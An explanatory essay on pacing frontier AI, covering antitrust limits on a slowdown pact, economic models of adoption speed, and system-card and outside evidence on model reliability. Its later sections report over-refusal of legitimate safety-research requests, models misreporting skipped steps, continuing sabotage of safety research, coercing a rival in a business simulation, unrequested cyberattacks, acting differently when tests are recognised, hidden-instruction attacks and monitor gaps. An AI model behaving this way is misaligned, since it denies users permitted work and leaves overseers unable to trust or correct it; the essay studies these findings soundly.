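Companies that would lose too much by slowing down alone could agree to slow down together, but this may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts treat an agreement as illegal, whatever the reason for it, if its only purpose is to limit production. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification probably couldn't save an agreement to slow down that a court put in this category. If the slowdown was part of a legitimate joint project, such as shared safety research, a court would weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

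Antitrust lawyers disagree about how a court would rule on an agreement between AI companies to slow down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge says the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety procedures that happened to delay releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output overall, so the law should protect such agreements.

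Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, based largely on the companies' public statements. They allege that an agreement to slow down reduces the value of their paid subscriptions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs agree that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but they don't want private companies to decide how. Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support or a waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin.

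Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public.

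Whether the leaders would gain depends on the rule. Expensive audits for every developer would hurt small companies most, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues. A limit on only the most capable models would help small companies, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. A law could also avoid the antitrust problem by limiting each company separately, with no agreement between them. It would still be unclear who should do the checking. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic.

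### What governments have said

President Trump rejected the September proposal, calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, his administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In Chinese state media, *China Daily* objected that a global safety system without China would not be global, and a *Global Times* article quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

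Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow down, but both have accepted some related measures. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. He also says that a White House accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Such measures could help governments verify a slowdown later, though they don't limit capability.

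Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with the waiting period and other limits on the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. That freedom could matter if Congress does nothing, since the AI Futures Project thinks states could plausibly enforce some of its options.

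## The case for setting the pace of adoption instead

Most pacing proposals would let companies sell their existing models as widely as they like. Some economists and computer scientists would limit use instead. A model usually does harm only when someone uses it, and the amount of harm depends heavily on where it is used. A system that gets one fact in a hundred wrong would be dangerous in a pharmacy but only a nuisance in an advertising agency. A government could therefore control how quickly pharmacies, schools and banks adopt AI without restricting research.

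The speed of adoption can matter even if the systems make no mistakes. Suppose AI takes over the work of a million people, and retraining programs can move 100,000 of them into new jobs each year. The programs can keep up if employers switch over ten years, but if they switch over two, 800,000 people are still waiting for new jobs when the change is complete. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* makes a similar point about employers, who can replace staff quickly or take longer to redesign jobs so that the same people get more done.

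### Waiting to see whether a technology is safe

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be harmful. The model economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Sectors that use it then try to switch back, but some can't, and the damage they do grows as the technology becomes more capable. The use of language models in secondary schools, for example, might be hard to undo.

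Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent.

A sector should switch when this year's gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

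Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

Q_O and Q_N are a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Damage is δ times the sector's output, and ρ is the discount rate. Sectors with a low δ switch to the new technology first, and the others follow as μ falls.

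Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, because the last term includes the loss from getting stuck. With ρ at 4 percent, a permanent loss that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 units if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 units if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster improvement also makes the technology more useful, but a sector that waits gives up only a few years of benefits, while one that gets stuck suffers the damage indefinitely.

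The table shows the share of sectors that should have adopted the technology if no disaster has happened, calculated from the paper's formula and example values.

| Years without a disaster | Improves 2.6% a year | Improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

The faster technology spreads slightly further at first because it overtakes the old one sooner. Its adoption then falls behind that of the slower technology, and takes almost 60 years to complete instead of a little over 40.

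This result holds only if the damage is larger than the benefit. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If it were smaller than the output, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt sooner. Uncertainty about the damage favors caution, since even a small chance of very large damage lengthens the best delay.

The example also depends on a growth rate very close to the discount rate. If growth were above 4 percent, the benefits of the new technology would be infinite and the model would have no solution, so describing the explosive growth that some people expect from AI would require a higher discount rate. The model takes the speed of improvement as given, so it helps a government decide when to allow AI into a sector but not how fast research should go.

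In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with high-damage sectors. For example, AI-written disinformation could be very profitable for a social media company and disastrous for a democracy. A single tax on all uses of AI would delay adoption but couldn't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and makes the others wait until the risk has fallen.

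### Finding the harm by using it

In that model, people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (a different author from Gan) shows that the results depend heavily on this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

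An invented two-year example, using his model without discounting, shows the difference. If everyone uses AI, it brings 10 units of benefit a year and, if it is harmful, also does 30 units of damage. Laboratory tests find a harm 60 percent of the time. Actual use always reveals it if everyone uses AI, and half the time if half of people do. The table shows how many people should use AI in the first year.

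| How people discover harm | Can they stop using AI? | 25% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | Everyone | Nobody |
| In the laboratory | Yes | Everyone | Nobody |
| In the laboratory | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Through use | Yes | Everyone | Everyone |
| Through use | No | 75% | 46% |

With a 35 percent chance of harm, the first year of full use has an expected loss of half a unit. But if people can stop, they learn from that year whether to continue, and the second year is worth 6.5 units on average. If they can't stop, the 35 percent chance of a second harmful year subtracts 7 units on average, which gives full use an expected loss over the two years. Partial use is then best, because it may reveal the harm before everyone is stuck with it.

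Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay belongs in the third row. With a 25 percent chance of harm, waiting a year for laboratory results gives up 2.5 units of expected benefit but avoids an expected loss of 3. If people can stop using AI, this reason for waiting disappears. The two papers differ on where people learn about harm, but whether adoption can be reversed matters even more, because irreversible adoption can justify some caution even when people learn through use.

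Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for direct effects, as they do for new drugs, but miss how people change their behavior. A chatbot might make students lazier by doing their assignments or help them as a personal tutor, and a test of the chatbot alone won't show which. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* adds misinformation and job losses to the harms that are hard to assess in advance.

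There is some evidence that experts struggle to identify AI's dangers in advance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that most observers were surprised by the popularity of AI companions and by the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users. Meanwhile, the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. People who had waited for experts to identify the dangers would have prepared for the wrong ones.

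OpenAI has used similar grounds to defend releasing its models gradually, a policy it calls iterative deployment. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it, so this is fairly close to Gans's reversible case. Publishing a model that anyone can download is much harder to reverse, as is letting a school system reorganize its teaching around one. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

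Some harms also take years to appear, even when a system is widely used. If a chatbot weakens children's reading over ten years, giving it to every school this year won't reveal that by next year. And even if adoption can be reversed, as in Gans's case, the first year's damage still happens. That is acceptable for a bad tutoring program, but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no one would be left to learn from it.

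### A limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. People learn more as the scale grows, but also as time passes, since some side effects take years to appear.

The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and revises later limits as evidence arrives. For example, it might let AI systems handle 1 percent of a country's prescriptions in the first year and 5 percent in the second. If few errors are reported, it raises the limit to 20 percent in the third year; otherwise, the limit stays at 5 percent. The regulator sets each limit at the scale it would choose if it were deploying the technology, given what it knows. The company can scale up more slowly without penalty.

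A limit on the pace of adoption works because the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, since other people bear some of the harm or it keeps more of the gains. If the company still goes slower than the limit, it probably has bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and the public benefits from its caution. If it has good news, the limit holds it back and some benefits come late.

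Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much more risk it is willing to take. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. By contrast, a regulator that has promised to stop for ten years may want to break the promise if the first two years go well.

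The proof covers a single company. A company that fears losing to a rival might go right up to the limit despite bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. And "scale" in their model can mean development as well as deployment, so the same reasoning supports limits on training more capable models. They thought the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because people had since learned a lot from larger models without significant harm. But they wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

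### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow in the work where mistakes matter most, even without new limits. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained under human control. They reject the common view that AI is like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

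*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes several stages between an invention and its effects. In Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title, the language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Next come early adoption, when individuals try it for simple jobs, and adaptation, when people and organizations change how they work. Faster research speeds up the first stage but may do little for the last. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects the whole process to take decades because so many things have to go right.

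Testing is one reason adoption takes time. As Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers of systems such as self-driving cars have to wait for failures in real conditions to learn from them, and people may not want to be the test subjects. A travel agent can tolerate a few wrong bookings while a system improves, but a hospital can't tolerate wrong doses. Hospitals also have to train staff and decide who is responsible when the system fails.

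Software has changed much faster. In his July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan acknowledged that AI had reached programmers and AI researchers first. Slow adoption also isn't necessarily careful. A hospital may take five years to buy a system and then let staff approve its suggestions by reflex, as many users of coding agents seem to do.

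Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting who can build advanced AI. Resilience means making society better at absorbing and recovering from harm. If nobody can predict how people will use a technology, it makes sense to prepare for many kinds of harm. *At a glance*, their list of their main essays, compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that can't do bad things.

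Gans says governments can build resilience by, for example, retraining workers, strengthening computer security and keeping an archive of authentic documents with tamper-proof time stamps, so that historians can later expose AI-made forgeries. In his model, such measures also reduce how much people need to learn before they adopt AI, because any harm they discover will be smaller. Many of these measures would be useful even without AI, since criminals and forgers don't need it. But resilience only helps with harm that people can recover from, which may not include a loss of control over AI.

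In the 2026 debate over pacing, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly question whether AI is about to change so quickly that governments need unusual powers. In May, they warned against skipping "the hard work of AI governance" in favor of extraordinary intervention. In July, Narayanan said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break from past trends, for example because AI begins to improve itself. In August, the two concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

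Two case studies are limited evidence, and other results suggest the opposite. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with about as much time improved it by 23 percent. But IFP notes that, as of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in overall capability. AI may be doing more of the research without making it much faster, perhaps because the supply of chips limits the number of experiments.

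### When the developer is the first user

The main objection to relying on adoption limits is that AI companies use their newest models before any customer does. A rule limiting hospitals' use of AI would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents ran on unreleased models. Gan notes that step hazard arises even earlier, in training.

Fast self-improvement would make this worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an "oversight gap" between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's staff can review all 5,000 changes made to its code each week. If AI agents raise that number to 50,000, the same staff can review only one in ten. The company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to notice mistakes. Safety research could fall further behind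 capability research because its progress is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehavior.

Limits on adoption could speed up capability research. A company that can't sell its models to hospitals and banks may use the spare computing power to train better ones, which is the opposite of what compute floors would achieve. It would also earn less to spend on research, so the overall effect is unclear. But the gap between the models the company can use and those available to everyone else would grow.

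One reply is that automation can also improve oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. Automating routine work also gives researchers more time to check results, though a company under pressure may have them build the next model instead.

Another reply is to treat AI research as one more sector that should adopt AI slowly. If a mistake there could do more damage than a mistake in a hospital, then by Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning, it should be one of the last sectors to adopt new models freely. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag is roughly such a rule. But slowing the use of AI in AI research also slows capability growth, so this policy is itself a form of pacing at the frontier.

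IFP's danger threshold for automated research combines the two approaches, because it would restrict only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm and would slow adoption as little as possible. IFP doesn't yet know which research activities should trigger the restrictions. It also recommends spending more on defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience.

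Better records from inside the companies would help answer that. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how often human reviewers miss AI errors, and whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as capability teams. Companies could report some of these figures to governments in confidence. If reviewers were missing more errors and AI was speeding up capability teams more than safety teams, limits on AI use by hospitals and banks would target the wrong users.

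## Whether more capable systems fail less

All four positions depend partly on how errors change as AI systems improve, which differs by type of failure. For example, an AI agent working for a travel agency might tell a customer the wrong baggage limit. It might make a booking correctly on Monday and fail at the same booking on Tuesday. It might help a customer pay with a stolen card, or, without being asked, cancel a stranger's seat to make room for its own customer.

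A more capable agent should know an airline's baggage limit. But it could also be better at fraud, so it will help with less fraud only if its developer has trained it to refuse.

### Wrong answers

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common worry about AI was unreliability, which includes false statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a company report on the model's abilities and safety, contains some of the most detailed recent tests of false statements. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

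In one group of tests, models answered obscure factual questions without searching the web and could say they weren't sure. Each model's score was the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. Mythos Preview scored higher than the earlier Claude models in the comparison.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer false statements. Suppose a test is scored as correct answers minus wrong ones, and an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the rest. A new model gets 65 right and 25 wrong. The score doubles from 20 to 40, and a smaller share of the new model's answers are wrong, but it makes five more false statements because it attempts more questions.

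Anthropic also asked models about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories. It first asked whether the theory was real, and then how people usually apply it. A model that rejects the theory in answer to the first question but treats it as real in answer to the second is telling users what they seem to want to hear, and Mythos Preview did this least.

Progress was less clear in a test of whether pressure can get a model to state something it believes is false. Mythos Preview did no better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, and two models released between them did slightly worse than both.

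Users sometimes ask for something a model can't do, such as reading a file that isn't there. Earlier models often invented the contents, while Mythos Preview usually pointed out that something was missing. But Anthropic chose test requests that Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, tended to get wrong, so the improvement over that model is probably smaller on ordinary requests.

The false statements that remain may also be harder to notice. An early version of Mythos Preview sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. Anthropic could still detect this, but the model's competence made it harder. The final version made fewer misleading claims about its own work.

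### The same task, run again

An agent that completes a task once may fail when given the same task again. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested this on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data.

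The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because users can predict its results.

Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. Suppose both succeed 60 percent of the time. The first always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, so its users can learn to give the other 40 to a person. The second solves each task in three runs out of five, so its users can't tell in advance which attempts will fail and have to check them all.

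Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble when the researchers merely reworded a request.

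The models also rated their confidence after each task, and recent models' ratings matched their actual success rates more closely. On the research tasks, however, the models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. A model that rates its confidence at 80 percent for every answer and is right 80 percent of the time estimates its overall success rate accurately, but its ratings don't help anyone find the wrong answers.

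The reliability score is designed to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so errors may still have fallen even though the score rose only slightly. The score also leaves out rule violations, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, which the newest models committed much less often. Rabanser and colleagues reported these violations separately so that a good average couldn't hide a rare disaster. Most models also already handled tool failures and changes in data format nearly as well as possible, which left little room for the score to rise.

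The study covers a narrow range of tasks, and another AI model judged the rule violations. Still, it suggests that recent agents make fewer errors, but that the remaining errors aren't much easier to predict. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone.

### Half the time or four times in five

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable, based on the time a skilled person would need for the task. By METR's measurements, Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, but 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about three hours.

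These figures come from a curve that METR fits to each model's results. If h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where β (beta) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Using 16 hours and three hours for Mythos Preview gives a β of about 0.83. The table shows what the same curve implies for higher standards.

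| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | About 70 minutes |
| 95% | About 27 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the actual limits could be quite different. But they show why a model that succeeds at two-day tasks half the time may still be a poor choice for work that has to be right.

The gap between the 50 percent figure of 16 hours and the 80 percent figure of three doesn't show that reliability is falling behind capability. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says the first figure has usually been five to six times the second. If so, the two have grown at about the same rate.

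The commenter also thinks the ratio can't plausibly be much below three, the value we would expect if a model were equally likely to fail at every step of a task. A model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks should then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about five hours. Mythos Preview succeeds that often only on tasks of up to three hours, which suggests that its failures aren't spread evenly. Some fairly short tasks probably include something it can't do.

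The same curve shows how a better model can fail just as often as its predecessor. If h doubles from 16 to 32 hours, the failure rate on a three-hour task falls from 20 to about 12 percent. But if people respond by giving the model six-hour tasks, it fails 20 percent of the time again.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap for Mythos Preview is uncertain. The estimates measure whether a model finishes the job, and many failures only waste time.

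### Obeying harmful requests

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tries to get them to help with fraud, cyberattacks and other harmful activities. Mythos Preview helped less than half as often as Opus 4.6.

An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email, so that an agent working for someone else reads and obeys them. The table compares the two models on both kinds of attack. In the hidden-instruction test, the models had reasoning turned on and no additional safeguards.

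| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests not refused | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Malicious requests while using a computer not refused | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Hidden instructions obeyed while using a computer, one attempt | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| The same, at least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Web-browsing scenarios with at least one successful attack | 80.4% | 0.7% |

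The web-browsing result exaggerates the difference, because professional testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.6. The difference in the second row is within the margin of error. But every row shows an improvement, and most of the improvements are large.

The fourth row matters most for someone facing a determined attacker. Mythos Preview almost always resists a single attempt, but an attacker who can keep adjusting the instructions succeeds against about one target in five.

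Greater caution can also stop useful work. Mythos Preview refused 18 percent of legitimate requests for help with AI safety research, compared with 12 percent for Opus 4.6. Many of these refusals were partial, and it offered to do the parts it considered safe. It did not refuse harmless requests more often in general.

Tests of models without refusal training show why refusals matter more as models improve. Anthropic asked such versions of Mythos Preview and Opus to run a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting. Mythos met about 60 percent of the criteria for a successful campaign, and Opus met 54 percent. In a second campaign, meant to inflame social divisions, the same versions met 42 and 34 percent. The normal version of Mythos Preview did almost none of this because it usually refused from the start. Better training had therefore made the model safer to offer to customers,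 but it would be more dangerous if someone stole it and removed its refusal training.

### Harmful actions nobody requested

A model can do harm even when its user means well. To test for this, Anthropic had one AI model invent situations for another, including fake conversations and computer systems, and had an AI judge score the results. It ran about 2,300 sessions for each model tested. Mythos Preview showed less than half as much deceptive behavior as Opus 4.6.

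Anthropic also simulated urgent technical jobs that were hard to finish without damaging something, with no one available to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3 percent of the time. It gave up too easily, or didn't look hard enough for a safe solution, another 0.5 percent of the time. Both rates were lower than for any earlier Claude model in the test.

Mythos Preview did worse when the harmful behavior had already begun. Outside testers gave models a record of work in which they appeared to have started undermining AI safety research, and asked them to continue. Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage in 3 percent of cases, an early version of Mythos Preview in 12 percent, and a later version in 7 percent. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning didn't match what it did in about two thirds of cases, compared with one in twenty for Opus 4.6.

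This situation may be rare in practice, since a model would first have to start the sabotage by itself, which the testers never saw Mythos Preview do. But the result is a reason not to treat "alignment" as a single quality that rises or falls, because a model can be less likely to start misbehaving and more likely to continue once it has started.

An early version of Mythos was also more ruthless in competition than Opus 4.6. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had several models run competing vending machines and told them that only the most profitable would continue operating. The Mythos version made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices, while Opus 4.6 did nothing comparable.

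Outside commentators mostly accepted that ordinary behavior had improved. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model makes all the same overeager mistakes as earlier models, but reportedly less often.

### The experienced mountain guide

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but thinks it probably also carries the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released. It explains this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

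Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable AI can pose more risk even if it makes fewer errors. When it misunderstands a request or pursues a bad goal, it can do more damage, especially if it is good at hacking. It often chooses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, so they are less likely to notice a problem. And because it usually works well, people have good reason to give it more freedom and more powerful tools, and to watch it less. Total harm may therefore not fall with the error rate, because each error can do more damage and a larger share of errors can go uncaught.

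Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were widely using early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single test run on a shared server, and it shut down everyone's similar runs as well, despite specific warnings to be careful. Yet these versions looked safer than Opus 4.6 when Anthropic tested how inclined they were to misbehave. The company attributes the increase in incidents mainly to their greater abilities and wider use.

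The guide comparison is persuasive up to a point, but part of the danger comes from the choice of climb. On an easy hill, a client is safer with an experienced guide than with a novice. Similarly, Mythos Preview would probably do less harm than Opus 4.6 if people gave it only the tasks they used to give Opus 4.6, with the same supervision. Its hacking skill is different, because it has that skill whatever task it receives.

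Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its previous models. This rating is a judgment about many possible kinds of failure, so nobody can check it the way they can check a refusal rate. In a separate risk report, Anthropic confirms that people use Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model.

### Setbacks with newer models

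More capable models do not always behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had trained. In tests of its behavior, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than all other earlier Claude models. It still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and its internal activity suggested that it recognized them as breaking the rules.

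Some gains were also temporary. Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94 percent of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64 percent for Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 then did worse in some responses on the subject. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing the model's standing instructions in its chat app, but still had to improve the training.

OpenAI had a larger setback with GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model before its release in a simulated computer network, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

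The rise of more than fourfold doesn't show how much more often Astra tried to attack. A model completes an attack only if it both tries and succeeds, so a weaker model may have tried just as often and failed. If Sol tried in 30 percent of runs and succeeded in a fifth of those attempts, the difference could be due almost entirely to skill. The cause would matter little to the owner of the computers. The filters were off, so the result measures the model itself, not the product OpenAI sold.

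Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what its users had authorized. It is good that the tests stopped an unreliable model from reaching the public. But if companies hold back the models that behave worst, released models can improve steadily even when the models companies build do not, so comparing released models can overstate progress.

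### Models that recognize tests

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when the situation is real. A model that recognizes tests could behave safely only while it is being tested, like a driver who slows down only when a police car is near.

Anthropic used a method that translates some of Mythos Preview's internal activity into words to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. It found such signs in about 29 percent of the test conversations, but in only seven of about 2,700 responses from real coding sessions.

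Recognizing tests could make a newer model look safer than its predecessor when it isn't. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 29 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 0.71 percent of them, close to the true rate. If its successor recognizes 90 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.1 percent, an apparent sevenfold improvement, even though the successor misbehaves just as often in real situations.

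The average may also hide the cases where people most need to know what a model would do. Mythos Preview showed signs of suspicion especially often in scenarios about being shut down or having great freedom when the stakes were high. Anthropic found no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others, which is somewhat reassuring.

A better check is to reduce the model's ability to recognize tests and see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing tests. The model then cooperated more often with harmful requests, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Overall, it still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. Test recognition therefore probably explains some of the measured improvement but not most of it, at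 least for that version. Suppression may not eliminate test recognition entirely, so the true effect could be larger.

More capable models don't always recognize tests better. When outside testers asked models to tell real work from imitations, an early version of Mythos Preview was right 78 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 76 percent and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 66 percent. In another version of the exercise, Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview. But as mentioned earlier, Astra's results were hard to interpret because it recognized tests. Anthropic says Mythos 5 also shows significant awareness of being tested, which it doesn't always put into words, and that its written reasoning is harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

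Rare failures would be hard to measure even if models never recognized tests. If a kind of harmful action doesn't occur in 2,300 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 770, at 95 percent confidence. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million sessions with no cases.

Records of real use can reach such numbers, and a model has less reason to suspect a test during real use. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours testing an early version for signs of misalignment. The tests missed the most worrying behavior, which the company found only by monitoring the model's work afterward. It found clear attempts to hide wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding sessions with early versions and in none with the final version. But the company can count only the attempts it detects,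 and a more capable model may hide them better.

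## Whether use has grown faster than errors have fallen

Tests of AI models mostly measure the error rate, so data on the other parts of total harm have to come from records of real use. Surveys track how widely AI is used, but their estimates differ. Data on uncaught errors are scarce, and there is almost no public data on severity outside driving.

### How much people use AI

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States in late 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 percent, depending on what each survey counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys. The table shows some of the results, along with the 32 percent figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper.

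| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI every day at work | 12% |
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work at all | 41% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | 78% |

Firm size explains part of the spread. Suppose nine firms have 5 employees each and a tenth has 500. If only the large firm uses AI, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but 92 percent of workers work at a firm that uses AI. If a third of the large firm's employees use AI, about 31 percent of all workers use it.

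Firm size can't explain the whole gap, because weighting the Census Bureau's survey by employment raises its figure only to 32 percent. Allen suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

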